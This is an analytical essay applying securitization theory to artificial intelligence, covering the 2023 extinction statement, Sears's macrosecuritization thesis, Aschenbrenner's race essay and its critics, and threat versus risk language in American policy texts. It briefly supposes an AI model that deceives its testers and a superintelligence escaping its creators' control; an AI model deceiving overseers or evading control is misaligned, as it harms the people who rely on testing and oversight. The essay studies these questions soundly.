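# The securitization of artificial intelligence and the move to exceptional politics

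## What securitization theory claims

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. Researchers in Copenhagen coined the term at the end of the Cold War to explain how non-military issues, such as migration, pollution or political dissent, can become security issues. (In finance, the word means packaging loans into tradable assets.) The theory is relevant to artificial intelligence because leading scientists and the heads of AI companies have warned that the technology could end human life, and governments increasingly treat it as a matter of national security.

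The theory came out of a dispute over what the word "security" should cover. During the 1980s, one camp of scholars kept it for military threats to the state, and another wanted to extend it to poverty, the environment and much else. Ole Wæver, then at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, joined neither camp. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), he objected that the second camp had adopted two of the first camp's assumptions, namely that security exists before anyone speaks of it and that more of it is always better. He argued that once the word covers everything worth having, it covers all of politics while keeping its old associations with defense and the state. He proposed to study what happens when somebody calls something a security problem.

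In *Security* (1998), Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde turned this proposal into a method other researchers could apply. Buzan had already sorted security into military, political, economic, societal and environmental sectors, and the book traces how issues in each sector become matters of survival. The three and their colleagues are known as the Copenhagen School.

### Security as a speech act

Wæver took his central idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that some sentences change the world instead of describing it. Saying "I do" at a wedding, for example, helps to make a marriage. Austin called such an utterance a performative, and later writers call it a speech act. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, sets out the three layers that Austin found in every speech act. Suppose a minister tells parliament that foreign ownership of the ports threatens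 the nation's survival. The words have a meaning (the locutionary layer). By speaking them, the minister claims authority to act against the owners (the illocutionary layer). The speech may also affect listeners, who may take fright, agree or laugh (the perlocutionary layer).

Wæver treats the middle layer as the important one. By saying "security", a representative of the state "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary" against some development. He traced the force of that claim to war. A state that loses a war for its existence loses the power to decide anything else, so survival has to come before taxes, schools and every other question. People can apply the same reasoning to any issue, military or not, as long as they can present that issue as the test on which everything else depends.

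### The parts of a securitizing move

A securitizing move is a claim that something threatens survival and that extraordinary measures are needed against it, whether or not anyone accepts the claim. The securitizing actor is the person or body that makes the claim. Heads of government are obvious examples, but Buzan and his co-authors also counted bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups. The referent object is whatever the actor presents as threatened and as having a right to survive. It is often a state, but it can also be a nation, an industry or an animal species. An existential threat is a danger to the survival of that object, so it depends on what the object is. A state ceases to be a state when it loses its sovereignty, for example, while a society may fear losing its identity. The audience is those who must accept the claim for the move to succeed.

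An extraordinary measure breaks or bypasses the rules of normal politics, and the actor justifies it by citing the threat. In a democracy, normal politics means open debate, legislation, trade-offs between competing goods, and review by courts. Elsewhere it may mean something much harsher. In *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, a long reply to critics, Wæver and Buzan (2020) say the phrase refers to whatever passed as normal before the security claim, and insist that they never meant it as an ideal of reasoned liberal discussion. Where secret arrests are routine, officials do not need to claim that survival is at stake to justify another one. An analyst therefore has to know a place's ordinary rules before calling any measure there extraordinary.

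Wæver's main example was communist Eastern Europe. Party leaders (the actors) treated travel, trade and human-rights talk from the West as a threat to the survival of the socialist order (the referent object), and so claimed the right to suppress them by any means, including Soviet tanks as a last resort. The audience that mattered was the regime's inner circle, which had to keep believing in the leadership's right to call for order.

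The theory places issues on a scale from non-politicized to politicized to securitized. The state does not deal with a non-politicized issue, and the public does not argue about it. A politicized issue is part of public policy and requires government decisions and spending. An issue becomes securitized when an audience accepts it as a matter of survival and so allows action beyond the usual rules. An issue's place on the scale does not depend on how much harm it does. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of road accidents, which kill far more people each year than terrorists do but remain a matter for ordinary policy, while terrorism has been used since September 2001 to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights. Military action is not always securitized either. In Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada's *Video Interview Barry Buzan*,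 Buzan observed that Denmark was conducting ordinary foreign policy when it sent peacekeepers to Bosnia, since nobody thought Denmark's survival was in question.

A securitizing move can fail. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, in *'Securitization' revisited* (2016), quote the 1998 rule that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". This rule departed from Wæver's 1995 essay, which defined a security problem as whatever the elites declare to be one. Scholars still disagree about how much securitization depends on the utterance itself and how much on the audience. Under the 1998 book's definition, a move can succeed without anyone adopting an emergency measure, as long as the claim gains "enough resonance for a platform" from which someone could justify one.

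Wæver compared the securitizing move to raising the stakes in a bet, because a government that declares a matter vital and then cannot control it loses more than the matter itself. Small states often keep quiet for this reason. Finland, he noted, was careful not to describe Soviet pressure as an infringement of its sovereignty, because it could have done nothing about it. The most dramatic failure he discussed was that of the Eastern European regimes in 1989. They had lacked popular support for decades and had survived earlier crises by replacing a leader and restoring order. This time nobody in the leadership wanted to make the securitizing move, and within months the old approach stopped working.

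### The extinction statement of 2023

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk* on May 30, 2023. In one sentence, the signatories ask that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" become "a global priority", and they list the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The actors are the Center for AI Safety and the people who signed its statement. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The best-known signatories draw their authority from science or business rather than public office, and several of them run the companies that build the technology they warn about.

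The sentence does not name the referent object, but "extinction" leaves little doubt that it is humanity. Securitization theorists use the term macrosecuritization for claims like this one, made on a scale above the state. The threat is literally existential, although the signatories describe it as a *risk*, a possible future harm, and not as a present enemy. The sentence does not specify an audience, but "global" suggests governments and the public everywhere, and in the press release the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, addresses the AI industry and the world's governments.

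The sentence names no measures. Hendrycks asks for guardrails, institutions and international cooperation, all of which parliaments and diplomats can supply by their usual methods. The two comparisons do not show that the sentence calls for extraordinary measures either. Governments met COVID-19 with lockdowns, but they have contained the danger of nuclear war partly through negotiated treaties, and Hendrycks holds up this record of cooperation as the model. Other open letters were more specific. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a page of frequently asked questions, the Future of Life Institute called in March 2023 for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence. Even these are not extraordinary measures in themselves, because a legislature could pass a ban after full debate.

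Whether the 2023 statement is a securitizing move depends on which of the founders' definitions one applies. According to a sentence in the 1998 book, quoted by Baele and Thomson, it is enough to present something as an existential threat to a referent object, which the statement does. In the fuller version that Buzan gave Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada, the threat to a valued object must also lead to a call for emergency measures of some kind, which the statement does not make. The fuller version is better because without that requirement any sufficiently grave warning would count, and securitizing an issue would be no different from putting it on the agenda. On that reading, the signatories made an incomplete move. The center's preamble supports this reading because it presents the statement as a way to "open up discussion", whereas a complete security claim is a reason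 to stop discussing and act. The signatories used the language of existential threat to ask for high political priority, and others could still use that language to call for emergency measures.

### Whether the threat is real

The Copenhagen School aims to explain why societies treat some things as threats and not others. It deliberately leaves out whether AI could in fact kill everyone, because the size of a danger turns out to be a poor guide to whether a society will treat it as a threat. Balzacq and colleagues begin their review with George W. Bush, who convinced most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. American forces invaded Iraq and found no such stockpile. Buzan's favorite example is asteroids, a known danger that has not been treated as a security threat. Astronomers know roughly how often large rocks hit the Earth, there are ways to respond,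 and by his account a person is more likely to die from an impact than in an air crash. Many industries and enthusiasts would also gain from a campaign. Yet he could find no country that had securitized asteroids, and he admitted that he did not know why.

Critics think the drawbacks of this detachment are too great. Knudsen (2001), in *Post-Copenhagen Security Studies*, granted that politicians misperceive and imagine things, but doubted that large numbers of them do so at once, or most of the time. In his view, threats exist independently of how they are perceived, and a scholar has to study both the threat and the perception. His stronger objection is that if the theory treats the claim that there is no time to lose as just another rhetorical device, it has nothing to offer when there really is no time to lose. Those situations test a democracy hardest, and they are when it most needs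 procedures worked out beforehand. In the case of AI, a well-founded warning of catastrophe and a baseless one may be made in the same words to the same audience, and the school's definitions would not distinguish between them.

The theorists have answered in two ways. Buzan argues that what one person sees as a clear threat another sees as a distraction, and that certainty is never available in social life, so deciding to treat something as a threat is always a political judgment on incomplete evidence. Wæver argues that even when a threat is real, handling it as a matter of security, with the methods that this brings, is a choice that someone has to answer for. He never disputed that environmental damage was serious, but he did not think defense was a good model for dealing with it. Vuori, who defends the speech-act reading against later revisions, values it partly because it keeps responsibility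 with the people who speak security, who cannot plead that the facts left them no choice.

Wæver's answer is stronger. Incomplete evidence can still be better or worse, and when Buzan describes a complacent society as one that fails to see an actual threat, he relies on the very distinction he sets aside. But Wæver's argument does imply that proof of danger would not settle what a government may do about it. Someone convinced that advanced AI could be fatal still has to choose between a licensing law, a treaty and rule by decree. The theory can clarify what is at stake in that choice, but the estimate of the danger has to come from computer scientists and others who study the systems.

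### Why Wæver preferred desecuritization

Desecuritization means moving an issue from emergency treatment back into normal politics. Wæver summed up his preference for it in the slogan "less security, more politics!" He wrote that pressing for change against a ruling elite that can invoke security is like playing against an opponent who may rewrite the rules mid-game. Those with the right to declare an emergency can use it for their own purposes, and he saw no reliable way to prevent this. According to Wæver and Buzan, any securitization, even an honest one, silences dissent by appealing to necessity, narrows the range of options, and gives more power to a smaller group of people.

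Wæver's definitions give a further reason. To be secure is to have a threat and a response to it, and to be insecure is to have the threat without a response, so the two are not opposites. Both are worse than having no such problem, in which case nobody has occasion to speak of security. Western politicians of the 1970s worked toward this third condition when they tried to reassure the Eastern regimes, so that party leaders would see contact with the West as a tolerable nuisance rather than a threat to their existence.

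Wæver also thought that the security frame often brings the wrong tools. On the environment, he collected several warnings from other scholars. Security thinking developed around hostile intent, whereas pollution is mostly unintended. It favors central action by the state, even where the remedy lies with many producers and consumers. It also encourages people to look abroad for the source of a problem and overlook their own part in it. This last warning applies easily to AI, since a government preoccupied with a rival's laboratories may look less closely at its own. Buzan proposed a deliberately undramatic alternative for the environment, which was to make companies, tax officials and economists count the damage in their accounts.

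The theory does not rule out securitization. Wæver conceded at the end of the 1995 essay that it may at times seem necessary, and his later position is that desecuritization is preferable in the abstract but a particular situation may call for the opposite. Emergency treatment concentrates attention and resources, which is why some writers on climate change, as Critical Legal Thinking notes, want more of it. Whether the speed justifies the drawbacks depends on the case and on facts about the danger that the theory does not try to establish.

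The theory raises two questions about AI. How far have the audiences that can authorize extraordinary measures already accepted that AI threatens survival? If a crisis suddenly convinced them, how much control would voters, legislatures and courts keep over what governments did next and when those measures ended?

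## Whose survival is said to be at stake

People who warn about AI usually treat either humanity or their own nation as the referent object. The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement meant humanity. A year later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was concerned with the nation when it recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to win a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the recommendation as a sign that Americans have come to see themselves as racing China, and quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

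The measures depend on the referent object. If the danger is that China will overtake the United States, the remedy is to stay ahead by funding faster research, keeping the results secret and denying China advanced chips. Politicians can also cite the rivalry as a reason not to regulate, a pattern that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces in American policy. If the danger is that AI could kill everyone, a lead over China does not remove it, because a system that escaped control in California would threaten people in both countries. The remedy is restraint by every developer. Governments would have to agree on limits and let outsiders inspect data centers on their own soil, which would limit their sovereignty.

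Suppose an American laboratory discovers that its newest model deceives its testers. Officials defending the nation have reason to keep the discovery secret, since disclosing it would show Beijing how far the laboratory has progressed. Those defending humanity have reason to warn Beijing, because Chinese laboratories may soon build a model with the same fault. The two groups could act in opposite ways even if they agreed completely about the evidence.

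### Securitization above the state

The Copenhagen School at first wrote mostly about what its members called the middle level of world politics, where states and other large groups treat each other as friends or enemies. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) restated the two reasons for this focus: large groups can easily present one another as threats, and it is hard to find an audience for claims about the security of individuals or of the whole world.

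*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) suggests why states and civilizations last longer as referent objects than humanity does. A nation has neighbors and rivals, and its members feel a stronger sense of belonging when they can point to a group outside their own. Humanity has no such outside group, so those who speak for it in the case of AI have to cast the technology itself as the enemy, and the system they fear most does not exist yet.

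Buzan and Wæver introduced the term macrosecuritization for securitization between the middle level and the level of the whole world. A macrosecuritization groups many smaller security claims under one larger danger. During the Cold War, for example, a government could present a strike, a coup or a border dispute as one front in the struggle between communism and the West. Buzan and Wæver call this linked pattern of claims a security constellation.

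The Cold War also shows that macrosecuritization need not unite the world. Its referent objects were the free world and the socialist camp, each larger than a state but smaller than humanity, and each side treated the other as the threat. A macrosecuritization of AI could take the same form, with democracies on one side and China on the other. It would protect humanity as a whole only if the rival governments considered the danger they shared more serious than their rivalry.

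### Sears's argument

In his doctoral dissertation, Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, tried to explain why governments so seldom do this. He completed the dissertation shortly before he died in March 2023, and the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces its abstract.

Sears notes that no world authority can speak for humanity's security and act on it, so the job falls to the great powers. Whether an attempt to secure humanity succeeds depends on whether they agree or are rivals. In a separate paper, Sears proposed defining a great power as a state whose capabilities threaten humanity's existence, and he counted three: China, Russia and the United States. By that definition, the states that must agree in order to secure humanity are also the ones that endanger it.

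Sears's next premise is that leaders hear two competing accounts of the same danger, one in which it threatens humanity and another in which it threatens the nation. The accounts differ about who or what poses the threat and what measures it requires, so a leader who acts on one will often have to neglect the other. When the account centered on humanity prevails, Sears claims only that agreement among the great powers becomes possible, so other obstacles could still prevent it. When the national account prevails, rivalry leads the great powers to put their own power and security ahead of everyone's survival.

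According to Sears, which account prevails depends on three conditions: the stability of the distribution of power among states, the interests of domestic securitizing actors and their influence over audiences, and political leaders' beliefs about threats. He concludes that macrosecuritization fails when these conditions favor the national account, so that fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the danger to everyone.

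### The historical record

Sears studied three cases closely: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014. *Against Aschenbrenner* (Futerman 2024), an essay that applies the dissertation to AI policy, lists seven more that Sears treated in less detail: nuclear proliferation, nuclear winter, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, the ozone hole, global warming, the climate emergency and the loss of biodiversity.

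Atomic energy is the clearest failure to securitize a technology on humanity's behalf. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control, and some wanted a world government. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead", a plain securitizing move in the name of humanity. His plan would have put dangerous atomic work under an international authority. It failed in part because the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union would not promise to forgo one until the Americans had given theirs up. Within a decade, the two governments had started building arsenals of thousands of warheads.

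Efforts to control biological weapons went better. A 1972 convention bans developing, producing or stockpiling them. Futerman counts the convention, along with the responses to the ozone hole, nuclear winter and nuclear proliferation, as at least a partial success for the account centered on humanity. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own program, as Russia admitted in 1992.

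Because the AI case is still open, the cases Sears examined closely include only one failure and one partial success, too few to show which of his three conditions determined the outcome. All ten of his cases also concern dangers that somebody had already presented as a threat to humanity. The list would therefore leave out a danger that officials controlled through ordinary regulation, without anyone claiming that humanity's survival was at stake. As a result, the cases cannot show whether a security claim on humanity's behalf works better than normal politics.

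His definition of failure is also a problem. As Futerman quotes it, macrosecuritization fails when a credible actor presents something as an existential threat to humanity and states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralize the danger. Because this definition already includes a continuing danger, it would be circular to argue that failed macrosecuritization leaves humanity exposed. The argument needs evidence that the national account causes the inadequate response, and the direction of cause is doubtful. Truman and Stalin had reasons to distrust each other regardless of how their officials described the bomb, and that distrust could have produced both the talk of national security and the breakdown of the negotiations.

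Military usefulness could also explain much of the pattern. Armed forces used some ozone-depleting chemicals, for instance to put out aircraft fires, but no great power depended on them for an advantage over its rivals. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons while others renounced them, so the great powers gained from it. The 1946 attempt to control atomic energy would have required one rival to give up the most powerful weapon in existence and the other never to acquire it. If this explanation is right, the outlook for AI depends on how large a military advantage governments expect from it, and better rhetoric about humanity would change little unless that expectation also changed.

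*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article that builds on Sears, offers another explanation for the nuclear case. It attributes the adoption of nuclear weapons partly to what historians of technology call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people do not agree that it is dangerous, and by the time they do, institutions have formed around it that make it hard to remove. According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of the article, Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

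The same summary gives one reason why nuclear weapons have stayed. They probably make major wars rarer, but lead to a far worse war when deterrence eventually fails. Each generation enjoys the benefit and passes most of the risk on to the next. Surveys have found that many Americans and Russians think nuclear war could well kill them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems, because it seems remote and beyond their influence. People could neglect a danger for these reasons even if no foreign enemy existed. The summary tentatively extends the point to AI, suggesting that if each more capable system brings large profits and only a small added chance of catastrophe, a company that cares mostly about the near future will always be tempted to build one more.

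In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) considers states' attachment to a stable identity one of the things that keep nuclear powers from disarming. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) compared nuclear weapons with climate change and found that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" such threats. On this view, leaders come to treat the danger as permanent, which removes the urgency that a securitizing move needs.

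These explanations do not refute Sears, since several causes can operate at once, but they do reduce his thesis to a more modest claim. Framing a threat as a matter of national security has often gone together with failure to protect humanity, particularly where a technology promised military power. The cases do not establish that the framing was the decisive cause, or that every measure taken for national security makes humanity less safe.

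### Aschenbrenner's essay

Leopold Aschenbrenner belonged to the OpenAI team that worked on controlling superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. By his own account, the company dismissed him in spring 2024. That June he published "Situational Awareness", a long essay forecasting that superintelligence was a few years away and would give its owners a decisive military advantage. According to the blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he expected the American government to absorb the leading laboratories into a national project by 2027 or 2028, and wanted them protected as closely as the B-21 bomber program. He also wanted the United States to use nuclear deterrence against attacks on its data centers.

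Futerman responded a month later that this was the kind of national account that had undone earlier attempts to secure humanity. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of its seven uses of "existential", only one clearly concerned the danger that AI itself poses to our species, while three described a race with China. The scenario that most worried Aschenbrenner was that China or another adversary would steal the weights of a model able to automate AI research. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.)

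Word counts are weak evidence of what someone ultimately wants to protect. Aschenbrenner often wrote of the "free world" rather than of America alone, and presumably thought that its victory would benefit everyone. Futerman answers that the motive makes little difference in practice. The Cold War was a contest between two visions for all humanity, and its participants still behaved like rival states.

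Futerman also held that the essay was performative, in the sense that Wæver took from Austin, because Aschenbrenner made officials more likely to start a national project by presenting one as almost inevitable. They might even enter a race that no rival had joined. During the Cold War, American leaders feared a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favor that did not exist, and work on the atomic bomb continued after the German project had failed. This concern has since become more relevant, because Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

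The most serious problem Futerman identified is within Aschenbrenner's own plan. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead of one or two years so that it could slow down near the end, perhaps spending an extra six months making sure that superintelligence did not go wrong. Officials would first have to regard AI as a matter of national survival in order to build that lead. They would then have to stop regarding it that way in order to use the lead, when the prize was closest and the fear of losing it greatest, and security institutions have seldom reversed themselves on such a schedule.

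The plan also assumes that six months would be enough to solve the control problem. One reader of Futerman's essay identified this as the real disagreement between Aschenbrenner and people who expect disaster. A lead provides safety if researchers can solve the problem within months, but if it takes decades, or if nobody can tell when it has been solved, a lead of a year or two only determines which country loses control first.

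### Narratives and incentives

In a comment on the essay, Stephen Clare objected that Futerman had treated the matter as a choice between two stories and had left out incentives. The same objection applies to Sears. Aschenbrenner had considered a treaty and rejected it as unstable. Once both governments believed that superintelligence would bring lasting military and economic supremacy, each would be tempted to break out of an agreement and would fear that the other was about to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues more generally that states with no central authority to protect them must rely on their own strength, whether or not they want to dominate anyone.

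Futerman admitted that he had missed the passage on treaties, but maintained that Aschenbrenner had barely argued for it and that an agreement's stability depends on what states want. Governments that want above all to survive may prefer mutual restraint to a race that could end in war. Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner had dismissed cooperation too quickly, but said it carries its own risks, such as the spread of dangerous technology or a lasting authoritarian order, so a critic has to show that national securitization is worse than attempting cooperation that might break down. Seth Herd, another commenter, accepted that Aschenbrenner had overlooked alternatives. He still thought Aschenbrenner was more likely to be right about the best course, but was very uncertain.

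In *The Manhattan Trap*, published at the end of that year, Katzke and Futerman (2024) turn to incentives. They grant the assumptions behind the race, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned chiefly with their own survival. They then argue, without appealing to humanity, that a race would be self-defeating for a nation that accepts these assumptions.

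A state racing to build superintelligence would have to overcome three dangers. Its rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence, particularly if superintelligence could disable their nuclear forces, and they might attack the data centers before the project was finished. If the project succeeded, its creators could lose control of a system that was, by assumption, stronger than the armed forces of a superpower. If they kept control, the few people in charge would hold more power over their fellow citizens than any constitution could check, which could lead to tyranny even in a democracy that had joined the race to protect itself from it.

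Katzke and Futerman conclude that the governments face a trust dilemma, whereas advocates of racing usually reason as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so promises of restraint are worthless. In a trust dilemma, each side likes mutual restraint best and races only because it suspects the other will. The worst outcome for either is to hold back alone, so whether restraint is rational depends on how confident a government is that its rival is also holding back. Inspections can raise that confidence.

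The argument shows that a politician can reject a race purely on national grounds, which weakens the link Sears drew between national framing and failure. But the argument depends heavily on inspection. Katzke and Futerman expect that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Rendall and colleagues are less confident about measurement, noting that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. A company that sells a chatbot may well use the same data centers to train the system that rival governments fear, so an inspector who can count the chips would still have to find out how the company uses them.

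The two premises of the race are also in tension. A government has reason to fear a preventive attack only if its rival believes that superintelligence would be decisive. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If governments come to agree with him, they would have less reason to race or to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that mistaken fears of a first strike could still make leaders quick to attack in a crisis.

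### When national measures protect everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells challenge the opposition between nation and humanity more directly. They borrow Buzan and Wæver's idea that security claims at different levels can be linked positively or negatively. The link is positive when governments agree on what threatens them, so that each government's defensive measures also help the others, and negative when they regard each other as the threat.

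Their clearest example of a positive link is biological weapons. Suppose the American government fears that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen. It could require developers to limit what their models can do in biology and companies that synthesize DNA to screen orders more carefully. The government would be acting to protect Americans, but preventing the pathogen from being made would also protect people in Brazil and China. Other governments have the same motive, since none wants private groups to acquire the means of mass killing.

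The security of model weights is a harder case. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine the US government making AI companies guard their weights so that China cannot copy them. The purpose is to keep an advantage over China, but the measure also keeps dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists and may slow the spread of the most advanced systems. Futerman was less sure of the benefit. In the discussion of his essay, he observed that a country gains little by racing ahead if its rival can steal the result. Better security makes a lead more valuable, which strengthens the incentive to race. Guarding weights is therefore likely to help protect humanity from thieves and terrorists, but it may also harm humanity by encouraging the race. The net effect depends on whether the government uses the protected lead to slow down.

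According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, national measures can also be a first step toward global ones, because a government can direct its own agencies more easily than it can start a multilateral negotiation. They cite the United States, which ended its offensive biological weapons program in 1969 because it judged this to be in its national interest, partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries. The Biological Weapons Convention came afterward. This complicates the argument of Sears, who used the same treaty as one of his main cases. If national interest helped to produce the treaty, the presence of a national account cannot by itself explain why other attempts failed. But the United States also had a large nuclear arsenal and could give up biological weapons without losing much military strength, whereas few people in Washington now think the country could do without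 advanced AI.

The link becomes negative when officials fear their rival more than AI and expect AI to give a decisive advantage over that rival. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect governments then to put AI to military use, spend more on the race, take less care over safety and find agreements harder to reach. At the extreme, a government that believes its rival is close to a transformative system might bomb the data centers training it. They conclude that the effect of securitization depends less on the referent object than on how officials describe the threat and what they do about it.

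One practical test of a measure is whether the government taking it would be pleased if its rival copied it. Washington would be glad if Beijing screened DNA orders and stopped Chinese models from helping terrorists, but not if Beijing started its own Manhattan Project. A measure that fails this test will usually provoke the response it is meant to prevent, but one that passes can protect humanity even when officials justify it in the most nationalistic language.

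### Power in humanity's name

So far, humanity has seemed a safer referent object than the state. Sears (2020) took this view in *Existential Security*, where he proposed a security policy centered on humankind's survival because he thought national security was poorly suited to threats to the species and could make them worse. In his view, security means protecting something from threats to its survival, and this logic is the same for a state or a species.

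In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) argue that the proposal to secure humanity is itself a securitizing move and deserves the same suspicion as any other. Security policy developed around sovereign states, with their secrecy, their enemies and their right to suspend ordinary rules. Applying its habits to the whole planet may recreate the state at that scale, as a world authority or as a few powerful states acting like one.

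Hobson and Corry ask who gets to define humanity. In the past, people who claimed to speak for humanity or civilization classed others as savages and used violence against them in its name. Today, speaking of "humanity" can hide large differences between those who produce a danger and those who are exposed to it. For instance, a few companies in a few countries build frontier models, so saying that "we" have endangered ourselves assigns responsibility to billions of people who had no part in it. Hobson and Corry fear that a global security elite would pursue the interests of the most powerful states and present those interests as everyone's.

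Hobson and Corry also worry that if officials may take emergency measures against risks to humanity, there is no obvious limit on what they can police. A threat is fairly direct, but a risk may be any condition that could make a future harm possible. They point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis", which led him to discuss worldwide surveillance as protection against technologies that would let small groups cause mass destruction. For AI, a comparable system might begin with inspections of the largest data centers and extend to private computers as dangerous models became cheaper to build.

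This is made worse because, as Buzan and Wæver pointed out, it is hard to find an audience for claims about the whole world's security. When a president claims that the nation's survival is at stake, voters, legislators and judges can reject the claim, even if they often fail to. Humanity as a whole has no electorate, so diplomats and scientists could persuade the leaders of three or four governments, obtain sweeping powers over research everywhere, and never face anyone with the authority to take those powers back.

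Hobson and Corry describe a danger but do not show that it has materialized. In AI policy, claims on behalf of humanity have so far produced many declarations but no world body with the power to search a laboratory. A national race also has an accountability problem. If the United States or China built a system that nobody could control, it would endanger Nigerians and Brazilians, who have no vote in either country. A treaty limiting AI could at least require the consent of many parliaments and expire unless they renewed it. Hobson and Corry's objection applies most strongly to a permanent inspectorate that could enter laboratories anywhere in the world but would answer only to the great powers that appointed it.

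## Threat language and risk language in official texts

Two officials may want to protect the same thing from AI, whether the nation or humanity, and still describe the danger differently. One sees a threat, such as a hostile army preparing to use a stolen model against the power grid, and wants to stop the army. The other sees a risk that somebody will eventually exploit weaknesses such as the grid's old software and developers' release of untested models, or cause a failure through them by accident. This official wants to replace the software and require testing, whoever the attacker might be.

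Securitization theory originally dealt with threats. Much of what governments have published about AI concerns risk, so it matters whether risk language leads to the same exceptional politics as threat language.

### Threats and risks

*Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) distinguishes threats, which directly cause harm, from risks, which lie in the conditions that make harm possible. In a theft, for example, the burglar is the direct cause and the unlocked door is one of the conditions. Corry calls turning an issue into a matter of risk "riskification".

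The distinction affects what governments try to control. They can only defend against an enemy, but they can govern their own weaknesses, so Corry expects risk language to produce lasting programs that make the endangered object less vulnerable. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, add a difference in timing. People who describe a threat point to a known source and a definite period, which makes urgent action seem reasonable. Precautions against a risk have no obvious end point, because the risk may come from several sources at an uncertain date.

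Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, applied the distinction to climate policy, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted their scheme for AI. It sets both kinds of security language beside normal politics:

| | Threat-based securitization | Risk-based securitization | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about harm | Something will directly harm a valued object and may destroy it | Certain conditions could lead to harm | The issue is a problem that policy can measure and adjust |
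| Demand | Defend the object against an outside danger | Govern the object better and make it more resilient | Get the most benefit by trading one good against another |
| What the claim justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautions and safety margins | Compromises with other goods |

Dutch flood policy is an example of the middle column. According to *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (2023), the Netherlands responded to river floods in the 1990s with a special law, a commissioner and a fund of about €1.25 billion a year until 2032. It has not treated heat and drought comparably. Few public problems have their own commissioner and protected budget, but the Dutch parliament created these flood measures through ordinary legislation.

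Language and measures do not always match as neatly as in the table. Morsut and Engen cite the lockdowns and compulsory masks of the COVID-19 pandemic as precautionary measures that the public accepted because the authorities explained them openly. But a lockdown confines people to their homes, and many governments imposed theirs under emergency powers. Officials can therefore use the language of risk to justify an extraordinary measure, so judging how exceptional a policy is requires examining the policy itself.

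### American texts, 2019 to 2024

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for threat language and risk language in 25 texts and speeches, most of them American, by government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, and the press. They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They took most of the codes from securitization theory and added the rest after a first reading. They counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together. "Security" came up 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times.

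Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mainly compare two official documents. In President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, regulation accounted for 20.32% of all codings and militarization for 1.60%. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, regulation accounted for 3.34% and militarization for 10.67%. The commission also referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the White House treated AI as a risk and the commission treated it as a threat.

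They attribute the difference mainly to the two bodies' mandates. Defense and security bodies are set up to look for adversaries, while civilian departments tend to handle new dangers through routine administration. Politics may matter too, since most of the threat-based texts date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call the political explanation inconclusive, and Trump's orders do not fit it well. His 2019 order had a section on protecting the American advantage in AI, while his 2020 order on AI in federal agencies dealt with security mostly as a side effect.

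The comparison cannot separate these explanations, because the two documents differ in author, year, administration and type. A president writes an executive order to tell agencies what to do, so it will contain a lot about regulation regardless of what the president fears.

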